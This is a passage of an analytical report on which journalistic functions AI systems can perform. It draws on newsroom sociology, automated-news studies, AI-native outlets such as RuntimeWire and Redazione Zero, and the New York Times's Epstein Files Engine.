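# Which journalistic functions AI systems can perform, and which resist automation

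## What reporters do: the functions of journalism

Journalism is the work of finding out what is happening, checking it, and publishing it for people who were not there. Newspapers, broadcasters, news agencies and websites employ reporters to do most of this work, and editors to assign, correct and approve it. For a long time, machines helped to carry and print the news but did not report it. Around 2014, large news organisations started using software to write short items from tables of figures. After late 2022, chatbots such as ChatGPT let anyone produce fluent text. Newsrooms have adopted these tools while fighting the companies that make them. In early 2025, The New York Times gave its staff an in-house AI summariser called Echo while it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles as training data, as Lewis, Zamith and Dodds recount in *Journalism in the Age of AI*.

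A reporter's job combines several kinds of work, so it is hard to say whether AI can do the job as a whole. Reading four hundred pages of council papers and persuading a frightened clerk to talk are both journalism, but a computer's success at the first is poor evidence that it can do the second. A journalistic function is a kind of work that a news organisation must get done, whether a person or a machine does it. Judging AI function by function first requires a good list of these functions.

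### Watching reporters work

The best material for a list of what reporters do comes from newsroom sociology, in which researchers watch people make news and question them about what they have just done. Gaye Tuchman spent a little over two years inside a television station and a daily newspaper in the same American city, going out with reporters and then following their stories through the newsroom. When she asked reporters to define everyday terms such as "hard news" and "spot news", they struggled, gave examples instead, and insisted that subject matter decided the category. Tuchman (1973), in *Making News by Doing Work*, concluded that they were really sorting events by whether they were scheduled and how fast the story had to go out. Herbert Gans spent three to seven months each at NBC, CBS, Newsweek and Time in the late 1960s. He had already argued in an earlier book that a researcher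 who relies on interviews alone gets "reports of behavior, but not behavior itself". Reese, in *Managing the symbolic arena*, thinks this limitation matters especially with journalists, who tend to cite lofty ideals in the middle of routine work. Fishman, in *Manufacturing the News*, worked as an apprentice reporter before he observed as a researcher, and he traced much of the news back to the official agencies that reporters visit on their beats (a beat is a subject or institution that one reporter covers continuously). A job description records what an employer thinks the work is, so it would leave out that reporters sort events by deadline, or that crime news comes largely from the police and the courts.

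These studies have two weaknesses as a basis for a task list. They describe a handful of American newsrooms of the 1960s and 1970s, and Wheatley (2020) points out in *A Typology of News Sourcing* that reporters now work more from a desk and rely more on recycled press releases and material from other outlets. And an observer in a newsroom cannot easily count anything. Leon Sigal avoided the second problem by sorting the information in front-page stories of The New York Times and The Washington Post by the channel it came through. According to Shoemaker and Reese's textbook *Mediating the Message*, he found that 58.2 per cent came through routine channels such as official proceedings, press releases and press conferences, 15.7 per cent through informal ones such as leaks and background briefings, and 25.8 per cent through reporters' own enterprise, nearly all of it interviews. So even two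 papers that had the money for their own investigations got more than half of their front-page material from channels that officials and publicists had set up for the purpose, which are also the channels that software can reach most easily.

Counting from the page is also limited because a published story reveals little about how its writer got it. To study that process, Zvi Reich, an Israeli journalism scholar, divides reporting into a discovery phase, in which a reporter learns that a potential story exists, and a gathering phase, in which the reporter obtains the rest of the material. His paper *The process model of news initiative* (2006), on the Israeli daily press, found that sources started 70 per cent of the contacts in the discovery phase, while reporters started 70 per cent of those in the gathering phase.

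That finding comes from reconstruction interviews, in which reporters explain step by step how they made particular items they recently published. *Why Citizens Still Rarely Serve as News Sources* (Reich, 2015) describes the procedure. Reich's team logged everything that the chosen reporters at ten national Israeli outlets published over four weeks, then drew eight to eleven items per reporter at random. Reporter and interviewer sat across a table with a screen between them, so that the reporter could look through the stories without revealing a source. For every contact behind every item, the reporter answered the same questions: who got in touch with whom, by what means, how often the two normally spoke, how credible the source was, and how much of the item came from that source. The 2011 round covered 108 reporters, 859 items and 2,381 contacts with sources.

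Excluding ordinary citizens, who made up a small share, 73 per cent of the human sources were people the reporter already spoke to at least once a month. Sixty-four per cent of these contacts were by telephone and 23 per cent were face to face. Only 37 per cent of the sources were clearly identified in the finished item. The figures cover national reporters in one country, before much of this contact moved to messaging apps, so the exact percentages have probably changed.

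Reconstruction interviews depend on reporters' memory, which Schwinges (2025) names as a key difficulty in *Qualitative reconstruction interviews to study journalistic practice*, though having the published article at hand helps. The interviews reveal work that readers never see. In *Justifying the news*, Reich and Barnoy used them to show that daily reporters routinely rely on evidence to test what sources tell them, in ways that are not obvious from the published text. *How News Become “News” in Increasingly Complex Ecosystems* (Reich and Barnoy, 2020) reviews more than two dozen studies that used reconstructions.

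### Seven functions

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists thirty tasks for *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, 26 of them "core", and scores each for importance. The list is a useful check on the sociology, though it mixes reporting with anchoring broadcasts and operating satellite phones. This report groups the tasks by purpose, excludes those that belong to presenters and camera crews, and compares the result with Reich's two phases to arrive at seven functions.

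| Function | What it yields | Nearest O*NET tasks (importance out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding news | A lead worth pursuing | Examining news items to choose topics (85); evaluating leads and tips (85) |
| Analysing documents | Facts from records and data | Checking reference material such as public records (85) |
| Interviewing | Answers to the reporter's questions | Arranging interviews (92); conducting recorded ones (83) |
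| Cultivating sources | People willing to share information | Establishing and maintaining relationships with credible sources (91) |
| Verifying claims | Grounds for publishing a claim | None of its own; researching background for "complete and accurate information" (93) is closest |
| Writing | A publishable story | Reporting stories with their background and details (96); revising (82) |
| Accountability reporting | Exposure of wrongdoing or failure by the powerful | None |

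The right-hand column has gaps for verification and accountability reporting. Verification means establishing that a claim is true, or who asserts it, before publishing it. It has no entry because O*NET spreads it across several tasks, although 89 per cent of the journalists who answered its survey rated being exact as extremely important. In the reconstruction studies, verification is something reporters do item by item and sometimes skip. Accountability reporting has no entry because it is a purpose, and it draws on the other six functions. It is listed separately because it brings obligations that a weather story does not.

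A hypothetical case shows how the functions fit together. A city council approves a $1.2 million contract to maintain its parks, one of forty items it passes in a single vote. The next morning, a contractor who lost the bid calls a reporter at the local paper and says nobody in the trade has heard of the winner. Finding news here means deciding whether a losing bidder's complaint is worth two days of the reporter's time and whether anyone would care if it were true.

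A reporter looking into a council contract pulls the tender, the scoring sheets and the company register. The winning firm was founded eleven weeks before the council advertised the work, and its only director shares an unusual surname with the council's deputy head of purchasing. The documents show a coincidence, so she starts interviewing. The council's press officer explains how the panel scores bids. The director says a friend mentioned the tender to him, but hangs up when she asks which friend.

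The coincidence becomes a story when a clerk in the purchasing office shows the reporter an email in which the deputy head asks a colleague to score the bids again. The clerk could lose her job for this, but she takes the risk because she has known the reporter for three years, and because the reporter has quoted her accurately on dull matters and once kept her name out of an awkward one. The reporter could not have obtained the email just by asking good questions that week, so source cultivation counts as a function separate from interviewing.

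The reporter then tries to prove herself wrong. The two men's shared surname doesn't prove they are related, so she finds a funeral notice that names them as brothers, and a second person who knows them both. She confirms the email with the colleague who received it. She reads the minutes and finds no declaration of interest by the deputy head. After these checks she writes her seven hundred words, and much of the work is in choosing the verbs, because her evidence supports "asked for the bids to be scored again" but not "rigged".

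Before publication, the reporter puts each allegation to the deputy head and gives him until the next afternoon to respond, a practice called the right of reply. The paper prints his answer and publishes the accusation under its own name, so he knows whom to sue if the story is wrong. The reporter then goes back to the next council meeting to ask what the council intends to do.

### From templates to agents

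The first automated news depended on people having already done most of this work. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its reports on company earnings in July 2014. Its journalists had been writing about 300 such stories a quarter, and the agency expected automation to raise that to 4,400 (Poynter, 2014). By the following year the figure was above 3,000, according to White in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research read companies' regulatory filings, share prices and press releases and built a feed of the numbers AP wanted. Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights, then assembled the stories using rules that AP's editors had helped to set (Roush, 2015, *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*).

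The rules are if-then statements. In a 2019 article in The Conversation, Nick Diakopoulos gives the example of an earthquake report in which the program writes "strong earthquake" above magnitude 7 and "minor earthquake" below 4. Automated Insights used the same approach for sport and wrote personalised fantasy-football reports for Yahoo and MSN, according to Wile's *This Is What A News Story Written By Robots Looks Like*.

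Testing at AP turned up a fair number of errors, but an AP editor later told Talking Biz News that mistakes had become rare. Automated Insights claimed that its own stories had "far fewer errors" than human ones, and Poynter (2015) repeated the claim. Nobody would otherwise have written most of these stories, as Poynter had noted at the launch. Templates worked where clean data already existed, and AP had clean data because people at Zacks had cleaned it. In the parks case, a template could have listed the council's forty contracts if the council had published them as a tidy table, but it would have had no rule for flagging a shared surname.

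A large language model, an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word fragment, writes without a template. It produces a paragraph by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment and adding it to the text until the passage is complete. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Because nobody writes its sentences in advance, the model can cover subjects that no editor foresaw, but it can also write fluent sentences that are false. When a model states something its sources do not support, the statement is called a hallucination.

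The usual remedy is retrieval. Software searches a chosen collection, such as ten years of council minutes, and gives the model the matching passages along with the question, so that the model answers from them and cites them. This helps, but a model can still misreport the passages. In a BBC test published in early 2025, which Lewis and colleagues describe, researchers gave several chatbots access to the BBC News website and asked them about the news. More than half of the answers had significant problems. One chatbot, Perplexity, dated the disappearance of the television doctor Michael Mosley to October and the discovery of his body to November, although he died in June. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the mistake is still worth remembering because the chatbot made it despite having access to reliable reporting.

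An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps on its own, using tools such as search, databases, email or a telephone line. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Lewis and colleagues compare agents to a tireless colleague who can take a pile of financial records and look for anything suspicious without supervision. On the parks story, an agent might open the council's website every night, compare each new contractor with the company register, and send the reporter a list of oddities in the morning.

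### Three questions and three levels

AI output has to be good enough for each of the seven functions. A summary of the tender, for example, is useless if it omits the date the firm was founded. But a system that reads documents well might still fail as a reporter, because much of the work depends on people who are free to refuse, and the clerk with the email is the extreme case. In O*NET's survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that the job requires constant contact with others, and another 24 per cent said contact most of the time. Whether people like the clerk will cooperate with a machine, or with a newsroom that runs on machines, is a separate question from how well the machine writes.

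Someone also has to answer for errors. In the survey, 46 per cent of respondents said a mistake that was hard to correct would usually be not serious at all, while 27 per cent said it would be serious. The likeliest explanation is that most mistakes in news are small and a few are ruinous. If the funeral notice had named two other men, the newspaper would have accused an innocent official of corruption. Somebody would have had to correct the story, apologise, and perhaps defend it in court. Nobody can sue a language model, so that duty falls on whoever published its work.

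The weight of that duty depends on how much a person saw before publication. In assisted automation, AI helps a journalist who still does the work, for instance by transcribing an interview. In reviewed automation, AI does the work and a journalist approves it. In unreviewed automation, AI does the work and the outlet publishes it without checking it. Human oversight reassures readers, though perhaps less than editors hope. A 2025 Reuters Institute survey of 12,000 people in six countries, cited by Lewis and colleagues, found that 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21 per cent with news made by AI under human oversight, 43 per cent with news led by a journalist with some help from AI, and 62 per cent with news made entirely by people.

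The levels can overlap in practice. At RADAR, a British service that Diakopoulos describes in The Conversation, six journalists produced about 8,000 localised stories a month from government statistics. One journalist read a sample of the stories, another traced their claims back to the data, and an editor reviewed the template's logic. Nobody needed to read every story because the same rules produced all the versions. A language model has no template to inspect, so a reviewer has to check each story against its sources, which uses up some of the time the model saves.

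## Finding news: monitoring, covering events and judging what matters

Finding news means learning that something has happened and judging whether it is newsworthy, or worth publishing for a given audience. Newsrooms cannot watch a whole city, so they decide in advance where to look. Software that monitors the news follows most of those decisions.

### The news net

Drawing on her newsroom fieldwork, Tuchman called this arrangement a news net in *Making News* (1978). A newspaper stations reporters at city hall, police headquarters and the courts, opens a bureau in the capital, and buys the rest of its news from agencies. Tuchman chose the word because a net has holes. An incident at city hall had a good chance of becoming news because a reporter was already there, while the same incident in a church basement had to be big enough to justify sending one. The early women's movement suffered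 from this because much of it consisted of small groups of women talking and changing their minds, which an editor could not send a reporter to cover at a set time.

Fishman followed the justice reporter of a Californian daily on a regular round of the police, the sheriff's office and the courts. At each stop the reporter read the paperwork and chatted with the people who produced it. One person could cover all this because the agencies had already sorted the area's troubles into cases. A criminal case moves from arrest to arraignment to trial to sentencing, and each step gives the reporter an occasion for a story. Anything outside the procedure was hard to see, even when it happened in front of the press table. When a resident made accusations against the sheriff at a county budget hearing, the officials treated the speech as a nuisance and the reporters stopped taking notes. Fishman called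 such things "nonevents".

Journalists publish only some of what they find, and scholars have mostly tried to explain the choice by listing the qualities that published stories share. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, proposed twelve and tested some of them on four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Several are obvious, such as bad news and powerful people. A less obvious one is how well an event fits the rhythm of publication. A murder that happens between one edition and the next is more likely to be published than a slow decline in a town's drinking water, which doesn't happen on any particular day. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, tested the list on more than a thousand stories from three British national dailies. Many of the stories had no real event behind them, only a celebrity,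 a good picture or a campaign that the paper was running. Harcup and O'Neill proposed their own list of ten news values and extended it to fifteen in a 2017 update, which added "shareability", the likelihood that people will pass a story on through social media.

A list of news values, an obvious thing to put into a language model's instructions, describes stories after reporters have worked on them. The council's parks contract, listed as one of forty agenda items, has hardly any news value. Once a reporter learns that the winning firm's director is the brother of the deputy head of purchasing, the contract has conflict, surprise, bad news and a member of the local elite, and much of what makes it newsworthy was never in the feed.

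### An automated round

Software can now cover a good part of Fishman's round because the agencies on it put so much of their paperwork online. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, built a small monitoring system and published its parts, so their work is a useful guide to the steps. They chose to monitor the use of generative AI in newsrooms because they knew the subject well enough to judge the results.

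The system starts with a list of things to watch. Hagar and colleagues used Google Alerts, which collect new web pages that match chosen keywords. A local newsroom would add council calendars, court dockets, police logs and the video channels of public bodies. Whoever draws up this list decides where the holes in the net are, just as an editor does when assigning beats. (Searching a large release of documents that has already arrived is a different job, because the pile is fixed.)

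Speech has to be transcribed before a language model can sort it. In *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*, Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023) used a program to transcribe 3,400 hours of meetings of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, and to separate the speakers. They used time-stamped agendas to help match speech to agenda items, and looked for members of the public by finding voices that spoke only during public comment.

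A language model then reads each text and fills in a form. Hagar and colleagues' form had fields for a description of each newsroom use of AI in the article, its strengths and problems, its effect on the newsroom, and a newsworthiness rating from 1 to 5. They tested this step on 20 articles in which three of the researchers had marked 75 uses. OpenAI's o3 model found 72 of the 75 and added seven that the humans had not marked. Its recall (the share of correct items that it flagged) was 96 per cent, and its precision (the share of flagged items that were correct) was 91 per cent. The newer GPT-5, with the same instructions, found 60 and added 24 wrong ones. So a newsroom that switches to the latest model needs to test the whole system again.

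Duplicates are the next problem. Ten outlets will rewrite one press release, and a reporter who gets ten alerts about it will soon stop reading alerts. The usual remedy converts each item into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, then merges items whose numbers are close. If the tolerance is too loose, the system merges a new development with yesterday's story, and if it is too tight, all ten rewrites get through. Hagar and colleagues' system read one article at a time and had no such step, and a sample of 20 items contained four duplicates.

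Depending on each remaining item's rating, the system can then alert a reporter, draft a story for an editor, or publish one itself. Hagar and colleagues' system only produced a spreadsheet for a human to read. A typical daily run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of monitoring, even for a very small newsroom.

### Do models and editors agree about what is news?

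Rating is the weakest step. Hagar and colleagues instructed the models to consider timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience, and compared their ratings with the average of three human raters. Depending on the model, the ratings matched exactly on 14 to 46 per cent of items and came within one point on 72 to 92 per cent. The second range is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because on a five-point scale a rater who gave everything a three would be within a point of every score from two to four. Measured by squared error, all five models did worse than they would have by giving every item the humans' overall average. They tended to rate items too highly.

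The human annotators barely agreed with one another either. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Among the three annotators it ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, even though they were co-authors who shared a specialism. If editors disagree this much, a model cannot closely match all of them.

Hagar and colleagues then ran the system on live material for a week, and it extracted 274 items from 89 articles. A co-author who reports on the beat rated a random sample of 20. The average ratings were close (3.27 for the system, 3.47 for the reporter), but ratings of individual items matched exactly only 27 per cent of the time and came within a point 47 per cent of the time. The reporter also gave high ratings to half of the items that the system rated highly, and the system found half of the reporter's favourites. It overrated vague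 descriptions such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which might have become interesting with more reporting, and underrated modest projects that had changed how a newsroom worked. Still, the sample included three items that the reporter rated highly and had not known about. That is a decent return for 15 cents a day, though a sample of 20 rated by one of the system's designers cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

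A larger group of editors had similar trouble agreeing. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) compared language models with 30 experienced editors, who rated 30 articles for qualities such as "Diversity" and "Forward Looking". The editors completed only 69 per cent of the ratings, and even with refined guidelines they differed over what the qualities meant.

Another approach is to train a model on what a newspaper has covered in the past. Spangher and colleagues matched 13,089 proposals put to San Francisco's supervisors over ten years with stories in the San Francisco Chronicle. The paper had covered 1,105 of them, typically one to three of the 50 or 60 items at a meeting. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-3 on this record and tested it on later meetings. The ten items it rated most likely to be covered at each meeting included 64 per cent of those the Chronicle went on to cover.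 GPT-4 without this training reached 41 per cent, while a simple statistical model that weighs individual words reached 51 per cent. Many of GPT-4's errors involved local matters, such as a scooter ban or the renaming of a street. It did better on subjects that were also national news, such as the response to covid.

Spangher and colleagues also gave two experienced journalists from other cities a set of proposals, a third of which had received coverage. The journalists were slightly better than the trained model at picking out the covered ones, scoring 63 against 59 on a measure that combines precision and recall. They preferred the model's suggested lists to random ones 84 per cent of the time, but this is a weak test because ten random items from a council agenda will mostly be routine approvals.

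The San Francisco data show a problem with using past coverage to find stories like the parks contract. The words "contract", "settlement" and "lawsuit" were all more common in proposals that the Chronicle ignored than in those it covered. Covered proposals also got more time at the meetings, an average of 7.7 minutes against 2.1. A model trained on this record will therefore tend to rank a contract low if the council approves it without discussion. Journalists told the researchers that councils sometimes put important policies into the parts of a meeting that pass without debate. Training on past coverage is therefore a poor way to discover what a paper has been missing, though it is a sensible way to predict what the paper will cover.

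All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much stronger and will probably make fewer mistakes in reading and extraction. There is less reason to expect them to agree much more closely with editors, because editors disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model can match them. A reporter's judgement also depends partly on facts that no document records, such as that nobody in the local trade has heard of the winning firm.

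### Newsrooms that run on agents

A newsroom can avoid most of this difficulty by using AI to monitor sources and leaving reporters to judge what matters. The New York Times has an in-house tool, the "Manosphere Report", that transcribes and summarises new episodes of dozens of podcasts and emails the results to journalists. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a Nieman Lab article by Andrew Deck saying that the reports gave the Times one of its first signs that conservative media were turning against the administration, and that reporters then covered the story. The tool let the newsroom follow more podcasts than a reporter could listen to as they came out. The evidence that it helped comes from the Times itself, and there is no published count of what it missed.

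AI-native newsrooms are designed so that AI agents do most of the gathering, writing and checking. The Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya built a database, Jindex.ai, that lists about 30 of them, according to *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a feature for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

The best-known case is RuntimeWire, which the technology entrepreneur Ryan Merket founded in May 2026 and runs from Austin, Texas. That August, OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Merket was not there, but he told Gizmodo (*An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*) that while scrolling through X he saw a photograph from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that contained a QR code for the conference's live captions. He captured the transcript, decided that the talk contained a newsworthy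 disclosure, and gave the text to his AI agents while the captions were still running. The agents checked it against official materials and records of earlier incidents, then drafted, edited and fact-checked a story. By Merket's account, the story appeared about six minutes after he supplied the transcript. Roush (2026), *When an AI news site breaks a story*, quotes WIRED admitting that RuntimeWire had beaten it by more than three hours.

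The six minutes measure how fast the agents could research, write and check, but they are poor evidence that the agents can find news. RuntimeWire's website describes a system that monitors thousands of feeds, but this lead came from Merket, who looked at a photograph, realised what the code in it was for, and judged that the disclosure was news. The information would have been public by the evening anyway, since OpenAI was announcing it to a hall that had reporters in it. RuntimeWire made it public three hours sooner, which is worth a good deal commercially in technology news and rather less to anyone else.

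Speed matters less to outlets that use agents to cover places where few reporters work. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI drafted and Abu-Fadel edited, summarises several such cases from Kahn's feature. One of them, Moj Kraj in Croatia, covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources. Software scores each draft on neutrality and other factors, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 drafts a day pass. Spread evenly, that would be one story per locality every four to six days. Neutrality is a property of the writing, so a dull but balanced item could pass while an important one with a clumsy draft fails.

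Alaska News tries to fill the same gap with an AI agent called Walter. Schlosser's *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska* (2026) reports that the software entrepreneurs Lee and Lucas Brown set out to replace the traditional newsroom with AI. By October 2026 Walter had published thousands of articles, and the site was running about 20 very local items a day, according to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026). Subjects included Juneau's new summer sales tax and a man ticketed for killing a bull moose out of season. Fishman's justice reporter would have picked up a story like the moose ticket on the round, because an agency records it.

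Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, gives its agents the most freedom. Kahn describes how it works. Every morning two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system selects stories and writes them according to a public charter. Separate AI verifiers check the articles and can block publication, and a last agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. The publisher, software developer Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not see the stories before publication.

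Salmeri has compensated by narrowing what the system may cover. The charter bans crime and court reporting, forbids medical advice and information about dosages, and requires that no child be identifiable. He told Kahn that the strictest rules apply where his own responsibility is greatest, and a false accusation of crime is the error most likely to ruin someone and bring a lawsuit. But the ban on crime and court reporting excludes a large part of ordinary local news, and police and courts are the agencies whose paperwork software could most easily follow. The outlet that relies most heavily on automation has therefore given up one of the easiest beats to automate because errors there could do so much harm.

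Readers of Redazione Zero can challenge an article and get an answer within 48 hours, and Salmeri decides on corrections himself. Abu-Fadel reports that the site had published four corrections by October 2026, including one for a fact-check that the system had misinterpreted. A low number of corrections may mean that there are few errors or that few readers know enough to spot them.

Two smaller outlets review more. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, publishes routine items from other sites' feeds automatically, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and checks every story about a town hall meeting. He estimates that the drafts are about 90 per cent ready. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud is the only human on the staff and verifies every draft before it appears.

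| Outlet | Human part in the work | Main figure | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times podcast monitor | Reporters choose and report the stories | Dozens of podcasts | The Times, to Nieman Lab |
| RuntimeWire | Founder found the lead and judged it newsworthy | Six minutes from transcript to story; over three hours ahead of WIRED | Merket for the minutes; WIRED for the lead |
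| Moj Kraj | Developer sets a threshold for drafts | 20 to 30 of about 100 daily drafts pass | The outlet, to the Reuters Institute |
| Alaska News | Some bylines pair the agent with a person | About 20 very local items a day | Marketplace |
| Tucson Daily Brief | Founder edits town hall stories; routine items go out unseen | Drafts about 90 per cent ready | De Leon |
| Redazione Zero | Publisher writes the rules and rules on complaints | Four corrections | The outlet, to the Reuters Institute |

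Nobody has independently audited the accuracy of these outlets. The Reuters Institute feature did not attempt it, as Abu-Fadel points out, and most of the figures come from founders with something to promote. "About 90 per cent ready" is particularly hard to interpret, because De Leon could soon stop checking if the other 10 per cent is punctuation, but not if it is who voted which way.

### Covering public meetings

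Automated coverage could add most at council meetings, because many have no reporter present and most are recorded. American states require councils to meet in the open, and many councils comply by posting video on YouTube. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) lists the tools that researchers have built on these recordings. LocalView is a database of meeting videos and transcripts from across the US. The Council Data Project helped researchers assemble a dataset of more than 350 meetings of the Seattle, Portland and King County councils to track how often subjects such as policing and homelessness came up. MeetingBank pairs transcripts with summaries for training and testing software that summarises meetings.

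According to Columbia Journalism Review, the hyperlocal news company Patch is working on a tool that summarises public meetings, and the Midcoast Villager, a weekly in Maine, has partnered with a startup on a similar tool. Alaska News lets subscribers search transcripts of public meetings and promises that every article links to its source material.

An AI system's connection to records of an event matters more than the quality of its prose. For its weekly feature *AI Tries To Write The News*, the Juneau Independent asks a commercial AI blogging tool to write up local events and prints excerpts with the invented passages in red. The editors warn that the rest may also be inaccurate. The general-purpose tool has no apparent connection to records of the events, so the feature shows readers what local news looks like when a model has nothing to work from. It is weak evidence about systems that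 work from a transcript.

A transcript can preserve remarks that reporters in the room would have missed. A recording of Fishman's budget hearing would now include the resident who accused the sheriff, and software could find the speech, though a reporter would still have to find out whether the accusation was true. For *PUBLICSPEAK* (2025), a team of reporters and data scientists built a similar system, which picks out remarks by members of the public at council meetings. The team calls this a crucial need for local reporters, and earlier projects had not extracted these remarks.

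Routine approvals are harder. When the council passed forty items in a single vote, the recording caught only a clerk reading out a range of numbers and a few seconds of agreement, with no mention of the parks. To find the contract, a system would have to read the agenda and its attachments as well as transcribe the meeting. To notice that the winning firm is eleven weeks old, it would also have to check a register that the council doesn't run.

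In September 2026, three candidates for governor of Alaska spoke at a forum held by a Republican club. Alaska News' *Three Alaska governor candidates agree on the problems, diverge on government's role* (2026) appeared the next evening under a joint byline, Walter and a person named Cale Green. The story's photo shows the three men at the event, so someone with a camera was there.

### Events that leave no public record

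*On "Having Been There"* (2007), by the journalism scholar Barbie Zelizer, examines why journalists attach great weight to being present at events. Having seen what happened gives them a claim to authority. Zelizer traces how the basis for that claim changed over time, from the vivid written report to the figure of the reporter on the spot, then to cameras and recording equipment, and finally to members of the public who happened to be present. News organisations were therefore offering eyewitness accounts without a reporter present long before they had language models.

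Reporters also attend fewer events in person than the ideal suggests. The Israeli reporters in Reich's study spoke to most of their sources by telephone. An AI system that cannot go anywhere is therefore less limited than it seems, at least in covering daily news, and the limitation matters mainly for particular kinds of event.

Livestreams are the closest substitute for attending an event. For a conference talk or a council vote, they may be better than a seat at the back, because the software gets every word. But the host decides what to stream and where to point the camera. The RuntimeWire story depended on the conference publishing its captions. A council switches the stream off when it goes into closed session, and the stream doesn't cover an argument in the car park afterwards. A reporter in the building can stop an official on the stairs and ask what the vote meant.

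Satellite images can show places that reporters cannot reach, without the consent of whoever controls the ground. After Russian troops left the Ukrainian town of Bucha in spring 2022, Russia said that the bodies in its streets had appeared only after the withdrawal. The New York Times compared satellite images with video from the ground and showed that bodies had been lying there for weeks, while Russian forces held the town. The images could not show who had fired. To find out, Times reporters spent months in Bucha interviewing residents and collecting security camera footage, which they had to ask for in person because it was stored on private hard drives. Their investigation, *Caught on Camera, Traced by Phone* (2022), named a Russian regiment.

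Bystanders' video can overturn an official account. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, the department's first statement described a man who had died after a "medical incident". A seventeen-year-old's phone video showed the officer kneeling on Floyd's neck. A monitoring system limited to police statements would have filed the death as a minor item. One that also covered social media could have flagged the video within hours, but it would still have depended on a bystander staying at the scene to film.

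A lot of news happens where no camera or feed records it, such as a beating in a prison cell, a safety complaint that a manager refuses to write down, or a lunch at which a developer tells a planning officer what he wants. Reporters hear about these events when someone who was there decides to tell them. Reich found that sources usually make the first contact, as the losing contractor did in the parks case by phoning a reporter. An AI agent can email or phone people to look for such sources, but it has to know that there is something to ask about.

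## Analysing documents and data

Some events leave more records than anyone can read. On 30 January 2026, the US Department of Justice released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. The New York Times's inventory listed about three million PDF pages, 1.1 million emails, 200,000 images and over 1,000 recordings. The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files* reports that, two weeks later, about 24 Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3 per cent of the material. At that pace, they would have needed some fifteen months to finish. Every competitor had the same files.

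AI is better suited to this kind of work than to most reporting. Once the documents are released, which in this case took an act of Congress, the analysis doesn't depend on a source's cooperation, and a reporter can check the software's output against the original pages.

### The limits of keyword search

The law that forced the release also required the department to make the files searchable, but editors at the BBC, The New York Times, The Guardian, the Miami Herald and the investigative outlet Bellingcat told the Reuters Institute that the department's search page was hard to use. BBC staff copied the files into their own database. Ravin Sampat, an executive news editor at the BBC, said an ordinary word such as "investment" returns too many results, so his reporters search for words that the people concerned would use less often.

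Keyword search only works for a reporter who can guess the words. Kirsten Danis, a senior investigations editor at the Times, said her team started with about 30 names and had dozens of search terms from years of earlier coverage. She compared looking for anything else to searching a "vast dark cave". One BBC story began with a listener who tried initials, shortened names and places until she found an email in which the former Prince Andrew appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein.

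Semantic search removes some of the guesswork by matching meanings instead of letters. It represents text as lists of numbers, as news-monitoring systems do to merge duplicate stories. In the parks case, a semantic search for "conflict of interest" could turn up an email that only mentions "my brother's bid". But it still returns a list of pages, and a reporter new to the subject can't tell which of them contain only what is already known.

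### How the Epstein Files Engine works

The Times built an AI agent to deal with both difficulties. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes it in unusual detail for a newsroom tool. Before anyone could ask the agent a question, Times staff had to turn the release into database tables. Software extracted the text of each page, a second program cut out the photographs and screenshots embedded in the PDFs, and a model that can process images captioned them so that a text search could find them.

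A reporter then types a question in plain English, or just a person's name. A language model translates it into queries in SQL, the standard database language, and runs them on three collections: the release and earlier Epstein disclosures, the Times's archive, and a feed of headlines about Epstein from other news organisations.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a reporter asks what unreported information the files contain about a person. The model writes a query for pages of the release that mention the person's name or a variant, excluding pages the Times's software has marked as duplicates. A second query finds Times articles that mention the person, newest first, and a third searches rival outlets' headlines for the name. The Engine combines the results into a report that cites its documents and has a section on existing coverage. The reporter checks the report's claims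 against the cited pages and does the rest of the reporting in the usual way.

The citations let a reporter catch a bad summary, but they don't show what a query missed, so an incomplete report would still look complete. The example query matches names as strings of letters, so it would overlook a page that gives only the person's initial, unless the model had listed that initial as a variant. The BBC's listener found such a page. Checking for novelty has a similar gap, because a search of rival headlines would miss a fact that a rival published in its twelfth paragraph, and the report would again look complete.

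### What the Engine produced

A prototype received its first question on 1 February, two days after the release. For a week, the AI team ran reporters' questions by hand and pasted the answers into a shared document, then opened the Engine to the newsroom on 9 February. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it roughly 4,500 questions. About 60 of the resulting reports were targeted, mostly on named people, and at least 20 of those contributed to published articles.

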